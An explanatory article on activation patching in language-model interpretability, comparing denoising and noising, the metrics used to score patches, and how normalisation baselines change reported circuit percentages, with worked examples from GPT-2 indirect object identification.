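# Comparing activation patching experiments on a common set of metrics

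## What an activation patching experiment measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), copies them into a run on a different input, and records how the output changes. If copying a single component's activations flips the answer, that component very probably carries information the answer depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. Other names for activation patching include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, though some authors use some of these names for only one variant.

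Authors usually summarize such an experiment as a percentage. For example, they might report that patching one component restores 60% of the behaviour, or that twenty components together account for 90% of it. These percentages may not be comparable across papers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that papers tended to differ in how they altered the prompt and how they measured the effect. Both choices can change which components look important.

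### The parts of a transformer

Most patching experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector to non-experts as the model's running state for that token. Researchers usually call it the residual stream.

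Each layer of the model has two types of components that add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position independently. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total.

At the end the model converts the vector at the last position into one score per token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

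$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits does mean something, because it fixes the ratio of the two probabilities.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. They use patching both to find circuits and to test them.

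### One experiment from start to finish

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". It can solve the task by outputting the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this.

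GPT-2 small does this task well. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that reruns part of the analysis, the model assigns a logit of 18.09 to "Mary" and 15.35 to "John" on a very similar sentence. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, so "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John".

That establishes the behaviour but not where in the model it comes from. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a patching experiment to locate the source. The clean prompt is the sentence about John and the bag. The corrupted prompt is identical except that Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The metric throughout is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

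The experimenter first does a clean run and saves every activation, then does a corrupted run for reference. Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. In the patched run, the experimenter uses the corrupted prompt again, lets the model compute normally up to some layer, and overwrites the residual stream at one token position in that layer with the saved clean vector. The model then computes everything after that point from a mixture of clean and corrupted activations.

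If the patched run ends with a logit difference of +2, the patching effect is 5 of the 6 logits that separate the clean and corrupted runs. Zhang and Nanda would report this as a normalised effect of 0.83, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run.

Each patch tests one layer at one position, so the experimenter sweeps over all of them, with a new patched run for each combination. This prompt is 15 tokens long, including the start marker, so a sweep over 12 layers takes 180 patched runs. Nanda found that in the early layers, the patch that restores "Mary" is at the third name in the sentence, the giver's name just before "gave". After a fairly sharp transition around layers 7 and 8, the patch has to be at the final token.

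The setup guaranteed part of this result. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only in the giver's name, and after the last layer, the model computes its answer from the final token. The middle layers are more informative. They show that the information moves to the final token within about two layers, without passing through the tokens in between. Wang and colleagues located the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name in those same layers. The sweep traces where the model keeps the information about which name is the giver's, but Nanda points out that more than one algorithm would produce the same picture. The sweep also can't show how the model determines that a name should come next, since both prompts call for a name.

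A sweep can also run over attention heads. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, across all positions together, and averaged the results over 500 prompts.

### Denoising and noising

Nanda's experiment copies clean activations into a corrupted run to find what restores the behaviour. This is called denoising. The reverse, noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run to find what breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two toy circuits to show that the results of the two methods can differ by more than their sign.

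Take three components, A, B and C, where C computes its value from A and B and feeds the output. Let A and B each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In an OR circuit one of them is enough. Now patch A alone:

| Circuit | Patch | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing restored |
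| AND | Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | Behaviour breaks |
| OR | Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Behaviour restored |
| OR | Noise A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing breaks |

B gives the same results as A by symmetry, and patching C works in either direction. So in the AND circuit, a noising sweep finds all three components, while a denoising sweep finds only C. In the OR circuit, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. A researcher who ran only one sweep would therefore identify a different circuit depending on the direction, even if the code were correct.

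Both structures plausibly occur in real models. A head that can only work on the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND. Redundancy behaves like an OR. In the IOI circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that start copying the correct name to the output when the experimenter knocks out the heads that normally do so. Real backups compensate less completely than an OR gate would, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. Noising would then greatly understate the original head's importance without hiding it completely.

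Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words (the vectors that enter the first layer). Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the contributions of the head and the embeddings. The same head can therefore score zero in a denoising sweep and get a full score in a noising sweep without contradiction.

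### The choices behind a published score

Direction is only one of the things an experimenter has to settle. Behind any published score stand six choices:

1. The prompts. Swapping which name is the giver, as Nanda did, traces the identity and position of the indirect object. Putting three unrelated names in the sentence removes the repetition itself, and so brings in every component that deals with repetition.
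2. The intervention, meaning which activations the experimenter replaces, where, in which direction, and with what: values from another prompt, an average, zeros or noise.
3. The metric, for instance the logit difference, the probability of the correct name, or the share of prompts the model gets right.
4. The normalisation. An effect of 5 logits becomes a percentage only once somebody has decided which runs count as 0 and 100.
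5. The averaging. The eight prompts in the TransformerLens notebook have logit differences from 1.72 to 5.77, and an average of 3.55. Some of this spread has nothing to do with IOI. Nanda notes that GPT-2 small adds about 1 logit in favour of "John" over "Mary" whatever the sentence, a bias that cancels only if the experimenter also runs the prompts with the names exchanged.
6. The threshold for calling a component important. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. On that rule a head's status depends partly on how large the other heads' effects are.

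The threshold can matter as much as the measurement. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names and used probability as the metric, their sweep detected three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, but only one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output. They concluded that their sweeps alone were far from recovering the complete circuit, and that the original work had needed its more targeted patching and manual inspection.

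*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a patching intervention by six settings: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace a component's whole output or just one connection, which values to insert, which tokens to patch, in which direction to patch, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. The paper tabulates seven well-known studies by these settings, and no two used the same combination. Each study's researchers also had to choose a metric, which is not one of the six settings.

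These settings matter because reasonable ones can lead to different conclusions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small and the IOI task by combining the options for seven choices, including the metric, the replacement values and the size threshold. All the options came from published implementations. A fixed rule turned each resulting circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the behaviour spreads over components. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) put the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) put it in late layers.

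This is a single-author preprint about one model and one task. It finds circuits with fast gradient-based methods instead of patching each component directly, and its inclusion rule discarded combinations so unevenly that one metric accounts for about half of those that remain. For these reasons, the exact figure of 73.2% deserves little weight. A contradiction between the two leading statements is harder to attribute to these limitations.

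### Reproducibility, replicability and comparability

Readers can easily mistake this kind of disagreement for a reproducibility problem. Three properties are relevant here, and a result can have one without the others.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting the same number again from the same data and code. Anyone who reruns the TransformerLens notebook on its eight prompts should get its average logit difference of 3.552. Research does not always meet even this basic standard. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability research written by AI agents, found code that failed to run and results that did not reproduce. In one case the rerun scored better than the original, which suggests that the original report had not described its evaluation correctly.

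A claim is replicable if it holds in a new experiment with new data. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. The notebook's eight sentences are a separate, much smaller sample, and they support the same claim, that GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a clearly higher logit than the subject. The two averages match to the second digit mostly by luck, because with a spread like the one above, an average over eight prompts has a standard error of about 0.5.

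The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to computer science papers whose results others have checked, swapped its definitions of these two words in 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced the change, and its *Artifact Review and Badging* now reserves "reproducibility" for cases where an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' materials. It is worth checking which meaning an older paper uses.

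Two numbers are comparable if they measure the same quantity on the same scale. The idea comes from metrology, the science of measurement, whose vocabulary is written by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Under the JCGM's definition of *metrological comparability of measurement results*, two results are comparable when both trace back to the same reference. The distances from Paris to London and from the Earth to the Moon are comparable if both trace back to the metre, even though they differ greatly in size. Likewise, patching scores of 0.9 and 0.1 may be comparable. Two papers may also both report a score of 0.9 but measure different quantities or use different scales, in which case their scores are not comparable.

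Published results on IOI can differ widely even without patching. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small favours the correct name 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the same model an accuracy of 79.7%. These figures could both be right. The 99.3% counts every sentence on which "Mary" scores above "John", whereas an accuracy figure may well require "Mary" to score above the whole vocabulary, including "the" and "them", which are among the runners-up in the notebook's example. The two sets of sentences may also differ. For the same 100,000 sentences that gave the 99.3%, Wang and colleagues also report that the mean probability of the correct name is 49%.

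Patching results can be fully reproducible and still not be comparable. Suppose two laboratories examine component A of the OR circuit, each with public code and fixed prompts. One denoises A and reports that it accounts for 100% of the behaviour. The other noises A and reports 0%. Anyone can rerun either laboratory's code and get its published figure exactly, but the figures differ because denoising tests whether A is sufficient for the behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary.

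Fresh data would not reconcile them either, and Mahale's grid suggests that much the same is true of real experiments. The random seed in that study decides which prompts go into the sample, and fixing it lowered the rate of conflicting statements only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Fixing the metric lowered the rate to 59.4%, the largest reduction from fixing any single choice.

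## The metrics in use and what each one detects

A metric turns the model's output into one number. GPT-2 small outputs 50,257 logits, so any single number leaves out most of that information.

### Five formulas

Let $r$ be the correct answer to the clean prompt and $r'$ a wrong answer that the experimenter picks for comparison. As before, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Five metrics recur in the patching literature:

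- Probability: $p_r$
- Log probability: $\ln p_r = z_r - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$
- Logit difference: $z_r - z_{r'}$
- KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence from the clean run: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{\mathrm{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_i p_i^{\mathrm{clean}} \ln \frac{p_i^{\mathrm{clean}}}{p_i}$
- Top-1 accuracy: 1 if $z_r$ is the largest logit and 0 otherwise, averaged over prompts

Top-k accuracy only requires the correct answer to be among the k largest logits. Unlike the other metrics, KL divergence decreases as the output gets closer to that of the clean run, and 0 means a perfect match. Zhang and Nanda therefore define its patching effect as the divergence of the corrupted run minus the divergence of the patched run.

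The logit difference between two tokens equals the difference between their log probabilities, because the normalizing sum over the vocabulary is the same for both and cancels. Papers that report a "logprob difference" between two single tokens are using the same metric.

Zhang and Nanda associate probability with Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the logit difference with Wang and colleagues' IOI paper, and KL divergence with Conmy and colleagues' *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The logit difference has since become the default, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls it standard practice. Some papers still use threshold metrics. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), for example, checks whether a patch gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice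 question the highest logit of the four options.

### One patched run, five scores

This example uses an invented model with a vocabulary of three tokens: "Mary" (correct), "John" (wrong) and "the" (other). Their logits, in that order, are 4, 0, 2 in the clean run and 0, 4, 2 in the corrupted run. A denoising patch changes the corrupted logits to 2, 3, 2. The last column shows each metric rescaled so that the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1.

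| Metric | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Rescaled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.016 | 0.212 | 0.867 | 0.23 |
| Logit difference | −4 | −1 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −4.14 | −1.55 | −0.14 | 0.65 |
| KL divergence from clean | 3.40 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.68 |

Accuracy stays at 0 after the patch because the logit for "John" is still 1 higher than the logit for "Mary". If the patch had raised the logit for "Mary" by just over 1 more, accuracy would have jumped to 1.

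The patch scores low on probability because probability depends exponentially on the logits. The patch lifts "Mary" from 1.6% to 21%, a gain of about 20 percentage points. Raising the "Mary" logit by another 2, with everything else unchanged, would add 45 points. This second increase looks more than twice as important as the patch, although the patch also raised the correct logit by 2 and lowered the wrong one.

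Log probability reverses this emphasis. Going from 1.6% to 21% multiplies the probability by 13, while going from 21% to 87% multiplies it by only 4, so the first increase covers most of the distance on a logarithmic scale.

The logit difference falls between these two because it also depends on "John". The log probability of "Mary" has moved 65% of the way back to its clean value, but that of "John" has moved only 10%. In this example, the gap between the clean and corrupted values is the same size for both names, so the logit difference recovers by the average of the two, 38%.

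KL divergence lands close to log probability for a reason that becomes visible if we write out its patching effect:

$$\sum_i p_i^{\mathrm{clean}} \left( \ln p_i^{\mathrm{patched}} - \ln p_i^{\mathrm{corrupted}} \right)$$

The KL score averages the changes in log probability over all tokens, weighted by the clean run's probabilities. "Mary" has a weight of 0.87, so its change largely determines the score. The small extra credit comes from "the", which has a weight of 0.12 and also became more likely. "John" has a weight of only 0.016, so the 58% that the patched model still puts on this wrong name affects the score almost entirely by taking probability away from the other tokens.

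Real models produce similar distortions. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer changes sharply near layer 15, when its logit overtakes those of the last few tokens ranked above it, and barely changes elsewhere. Near layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponds to a sharp jump in probability. After that layer, the log probability flattens out because the model already puts most of its probability on the correct answer. Readers would draw different conclusions about which layers matter depending on which curve they saw.

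### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda ran what they believed to be the first systematic study of these choices. In one experiment, they studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Meng and colleagues had proposed that the model processes such facts in its MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP outputs at every token position, five adjacent layers at a time, and summed the effects over layers. They divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

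With token replacement, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference, so the same patches show a strong concentration at the last subject token by one metric and a slight one by the other. The original corruption method, which adds Gaussian noise to the subject instead of replacing it with a different landmark, gave ratios of 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference. In the 0.77 case, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. With both corruption methods, the metric that Meng and colleagues used, probability, favours their hypothesis more.

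The last subject token still has a substantial effect by either measure, so this result doesn't refute the hypothesis. We should expect it if the exponential in the probability metric stretches the largest effects and compresses the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this distortion when they call probability plots overly sharp.

The second experiment used IOI again, where Wang and colleagues had found two "negative name movers", heads 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer, then head), that push the model away from the correct name. With swapped names, probability and the logit difference detected the same number of name movers, S-inhibition heads (which steer the model away from the repeated name) and induction heads. The logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative name movers, but probability missed 11.10.

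Probability can miss negative heads because the average probability of the original answer is already 0.03 after corruption, so no patch can reduce it by more than 0.03. The mean effect over heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the detection threshold for negative heads at −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. To be detected, a head would have to cut the probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was missed even though, on these averages, it cut the probability nearly fourfold, to about 0.008.

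Zhang and Nanda's follow-up suggests that a slightly looser threshold would not have caught it. They replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Probability then missed both negative heads, while the logit difference still detected them. With Gaussian noise, the corrupted probability was 0.13, which left more room to fall, and probability detected both heads too. The problem is that probability cannot fall below zero, so it can miss more negative effects when the corruption makes the right answer less likely.

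### The case for the logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for locating components, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it as the metric to trust when several disagree. Their case has three premises of unequal strength.

The first is that components contribute to the logit difference additively. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the final logits are, apart from a normalisation step, a linear function of it. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies a transformer that predicts a property of elliptic curves, writes the logit difference as a sum over heads $h$ and layers $\ell$:

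$$\Delta_{\mathrm{logit}} = \sum_{\ell,h} w \cdot z^{(\ell,h)} + \sum_{\ell} w \cdot m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $z^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of an attention head, $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of an MLP layer, and $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that separates the two answers. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name contributes +1 in favour of "Mary", whatever the rest of the model is doing. Measured in probability, the same head's effect would depend on the starting probability. With only two candidate answers, adding 2 to the correct answer's logit raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% if it starts at 0.2%, but from 27% to 73% if it starts at 27%.

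However, this formula covers only what a component writes directly to the output. Patching also changes everything that later layers compute from that component, and these indirect effects needn't be additive. Backup heads are one known case where they aren't. Zhang and Nanda also tested additivity more or less directly, by patching several adjacent MLP layers together and comparing the result with the sum of the single-layer effects. Across metrics, window sizes and corruption methods, the joint patch typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, the setting that Meng and colleagues used, it was 40% to 75% higher.

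There's also evidence that a single patch doesn't act in proportion to its size. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, gradually moved an early activation of GPT-2 small towards an activation from another text. The final layer hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly. The steepest change came on average after about 20 units of movement, and the target was typically about 40 units from the starting point. They measured distance in the last layer, not logit differences, so the result bears on the premise only indirectly. But if half a patch can have much less than half the effect, scores in logits are only approximately additive. I think the approximation is good enough to prefer logits to probabilities, but too weak to justify adding up the effects of ten heads and calling the total a percentage explained.

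The second premise is that the logit difference reveals negative components. Zhang and Nanda's results support this well, since the metric has no lower bound. The same property causes trouble when researchers score a whole circuit instead of a single head, because a circuit that leaves out the negative heads can exceed the full model's logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with only half of the positive components and none of the negative ones might look complete, and they describe this as an unsolved problem. Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence because it penalises deviations in both directions, but Miller and colleagues' work on circuit scores suggests that changing the metric won't be enough to rank circuits correctly.

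The third premise is that boosts shared by both answers cancel. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. It helps the model produce a name, but not choose between "Mary" and "John". Restoring this head with a patch raises both logits but leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the metric correctly shows no effect. Probability and log probability would both increase.

Logit difference cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of both names equally, but how useful this is depends on how the prompt is corrupted. If the corruption only swaps the names, such a head does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing under any metric, as Zhang and Nanda acknowledge in a footnote. The cancellation is useful with broader corruptions, such as noise or random words, where the corrupted prompt no longer calls for a name.

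### What the logit difference leaves out

Because of that cancellation, the other 50,255 tokens have no influence on the score. In the three-token model, a patch that produces logits of 4, 0 and 10 has a logit difference of 4, the same as in the clean run, so it gets a perfect score of 1 even though the model now gives "the" a probability of 99.7%. The same patch scores −0.45 on KL divergence, which is worse than no patch at all.

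A patch that breaks the model can also score well. The corrupted model gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any damage that flattens the distribution lowers that answer's probability most. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this the main source of false positives for the metric. If we extend the example to GPT-2's vocabulary, with the additional tokens at negligible probability in the clean and corrupted runs, a patch that makes all 50,257 tokens equally likely gives the two names equal logits. Their logit difference is then 0, halfway between −4 and 4, so the patch scores 0.5 on this metric and −1.67 by log probability.

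Recent papers deal with this by reporting additional measurements. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, reports the recovery of the logit difference and a count of flipped answers. A flip counts only if the two candidate answers together hold at least 30% of the probability, and both of the broken patches above would fail that test. The recovery score has no such requirement, so a reader has to look at both. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference and the separate log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers. The separate log probabilities would show that the patch in the three-token example moved "Mary" by 65% and "John" by only 10%.

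I think the separate log probabilities are the better option. They need no arbitrary cut-off and add almost no computation, because running the model takes far more compute than scoring its output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics for the same reason.

The logit difference also requires a wrong answer. IOI provides one, since the sentence contains exactly two names. Gaussian noise doesn't, so Zhang and Nanda took the wrong answer from their token-replacement pairs. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* avoids choosing one by comparing the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options. This works when the question has a fixed list of options.

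Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, use whichever wrong token currently has the highest logit:

$$M = z_r - \max_{i \neq r} z_i$$

In the three-token example, this margin is 2 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The rescaled score is 0.5, which differs from the five earlier scores for the same example. The metric would also detect the problem with the patch that made "the" overwhelmingly likely, giving it a score of −0.33. However, the competitor is "the" in the clean run and "John" in the other two, so the metric no longer measures a preference between two fixed answers and loses some of the additivity that made logits attractive.

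Dura and colleagues combine this margin with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average. Whole-distribution metrics cover every token and don't require a wrong answer for comparison, but they also respond to changes that are irrelevant to the task.

KL divergence can also miss changes that a researcher cares about. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patched 48 pairs of prompts that differed in how expert the model's conversation partner seemed. The KL divergences were around $10^{-8}$, and the paper omitted them from its results as too small to be useful. Over the same forward passes, the overlap between the five most likely tokens before and after patching fell from 0.97 for patches in the first layers to about 0.67 for patches at layer 32. This may be because a single token held nearly all the probability,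 so the less likely tokens could change rank with almost no effect on KL divergence. Giglemiani and colleagues similarly complained that KL plots tend to obscure the initial flat region they wanted to study. When the two distributions nearly match, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so small changes all look like zero.

The choice of metric doesn't always matter. In a study of how models follow instructions, *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure of similarity inside the model and found nearly the same heads and neurons with both. This is one paper's check of its own method, but it suggests that a few dominant components will rank highest under quite different metrics, and that the metric matters most for components with moderate or negative effects.

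### Answers longer than one token

All five formulas score one token at one position, but many answers span several tokens. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 40 and 45 begin with the same token, and the logit difference between their first tokens is zero in every run.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, faced this problem with models that read values off bar charts. They score the complete answer with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the answer token by token and recording the probability it gives to each one, regardless of what it would have written itself. The score of an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1$ to $a_T$ is the sum of the log probabilities:

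$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

The metric is then the score of the original answer minus the score of the counterfactual one. For one-token answers, this is the ordinary logit difference. For longer answers, the model predicts the tokens after the two answers diverge from different contexts, so the sums over the vocabulary no longer cancel there. The metric therefore depends partly on tokens outside both answers, which do not affect the ordinary logit difference.

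Refusing a harmful request makes the problem harder, because there's no fixed correct answer and the response may run to many sentences. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared a model with a copy whose activations they had shifted towards or away from refusal. They fed both the same response and, at each position, computed the logit difference between the shifted model's most likely token and the original's. They skipped positions where the two models agreed, because the difference there is zero, and averaged over the rest. This supplies a wrong answer automatically at each of these positions. It also gives each disagreement equal weight, whether the models differ over "Sorry" and "Sure" or over two synonyms in the fourth sentence.

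Two other studies avoid scoring the whole text. Dura and colleagues, who patch activations from step-by-step reasoning into a run without it, make every response end with the phrase "The answer is" and score only the next token. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) lets the patched model write its response and reports how often it succeeds. A success rate is easy to understand and measures what people ultimately want to know, but like accuracy, it misses partial effects that don't change whether the response succeeds.

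These scores aren't interchangeable even when they share a name. A "normalised recovery" of 0.8 might be based on the log probability of a whole number, an average over the positions where two models disagree, or a single token after a fixed phrase.

### The tokens that enter the average

When researchers score ordinary text instead of constructed prompts, every token becomes a target, and the mix of targets can determine the result. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li et al., 2026) audits this problem in experiments that damage early or late layers and compare the effect on two collections of text. Most of its tests use ablation, not patching, but the scoring problem is the same.

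They compared worked solutions to school maths problems (the GSM8K dataset) with Wikipedia articles. Their intervention moved the output of each layer in the first or last third of the model 20% of the way towards its average. They measured damage $D$ as the loss of top-1 accuracy when the model had to predict the token three positions ahead, and computed

$$\left[ D_{\mathrm{early}}(\text{maths}) - D_{\mathrm{early}}(\text{wiki}) \right] - \left[ D_{\mathrm{late}}(\text{maths}) - D_{\mathrm{late}}(\text{wiki}) \right]$$

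A positive value would normally suggest that early layers matter especially for mathematics. The value was positive in all five models tested, and between 0.025 and 0.043 in the three analysed in full.

The effect came entirely from whitespace tokens. In those three models, the value was between 0.52 and 0.82 for whitespace targets and zero or negative for every other type of token. Without whitespace, the overall value became negative in all three. Damage to the late layers had made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths solutions, whatever the right token was. This raised accuracy on whitespace, which often appears as separate tokens in maths solutions, from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The formula subtracts late damage and counts an accuracy gain as negative damage, so the rise made the early layers look important.

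Li and colleagues then rescored matched runs with the log probability of the target:

| Model | All targets, top-1 | All targets, log probability | Whitespace, log probability | Content words, log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.026 | −1.031 | +0.444 | −1.062 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.042 | +0.141 | +1.448 | −0.266 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.041 | +0.249 | +0.961 | −0.046 |

The two metrics have different units, so only their signs are comparable. The overall sign flips for Qwen, probably because top-1 accuracy is unaffected by positions where the model is wrong both before and after the damage, which must be common three tokens ahead, whereas log probability counts every position. Llama and Gemma stay positive, so switching to a continuous metric didn't remove the misleading result. Separating the target types did, with positive estimates for whitespace and negative estimates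 for content words in all three models. The margin over the best competing token gave nearly the same pattern, except that one of the six content-word estimates was positive but indistinguishable from zero.

The main setting is unusual, since few patching studies have the model predict a token three positions ahead. The large whitespace effect disappeared when Li and colleagues instead mixed in activations from another text and had the model predict the next token. Tasks like IOI are also less exposed, because the answer is always a name. The risk is greater in studies that average over natural text, but researchers can easily check for it by recording which token each score refers to.

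## How normalisation and averaging change the reported percentage

When researchers score a circuit as a percentage, 100% is usually the full model's logit difference on the clean prompts. They agree much less on what 0% represents, and they differ in how they combine the results from many prompts into one figure.

### Three zeros for one circuit

Researchers score a circuit by replacing activations outside it and measuring the logit difference that remains, $L_{\text{circuit}}$. The simplest score is the plain ratio, which Miller and colleagues adopted from Wang and colleagues' IOI paper:

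$$\frac{L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{full}}}$$

Its 0% is a logit difference of zero, where the circuit has no preference between the two names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead subtract the logit difference of the fully ablated model, in which every component has a replacement value and the circuit is therefore empty:

$$\frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

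Zhang and Nanda subtract the corrupted run. They use this for patches of single components, but the same formula works for a circuit:

$$\frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit 3, the fully ablated model 1 and the corrupted run −4.

| Score | What counts as 0% | Calculation | Result |
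|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | No preference (0) | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Ablation baseline | Fully ablated model (1) | (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) | 67% |
| Corruption baseline | Corrupted run (−4) | (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) | 88% |

In all three rows the circuit falls short of the full model by 1 logit. The scores differ because the full model is 4, 3 or 8 logits above the baseline that counts as 0%, and the shortfall is measured as a fraction of that distance. Lowering the baseline therefore raises the score of any circuit that falls short. Wang and colleagues' plain ratio of 87%, with a full-model average of 3.56, implies a shortfall of about 0.46 logits. If the corrupted prompts had the names swapped, their average would be about −3.56 by symmetry, and using that as the baseline would give a score of 94% for the same shortfall.

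For one model and one set of prompts, the choice of which value counts as 0% can't change which of two circuits scores higher on average logit difference, because all three scores increase linearly with $L_{\text{circuit}}$. It can change the order when the circuits come from different models or tasks. For example, a second model might have a logit difference of 4 in full, 3 when fully ablated and 3.5 for the circuit. The plain ratio gives this circuit 88%, higher than the 75% above, but the ablation baseline gives it 50%, lower than the 67% above.

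The ablation and corruption baselines are the same if the experimenter replaces every component's activations with those from the corrupted prompt, because the empty circuit then computes the same output as the corrupted run. They differ if the experimenter uses mean ablation or lets some components keep their clean activations.

Mueller and colleagues chose their formula because both 0 and 1 are meaningful on its scale. They also mention reporting the difference between the circuit and the full model, here 1 logit, instead of a ratio. This doesn't require a zero point, but a difference of 1 logit is small for a model with a preference of 10 logits and large for a model with a preference of 1 logit.

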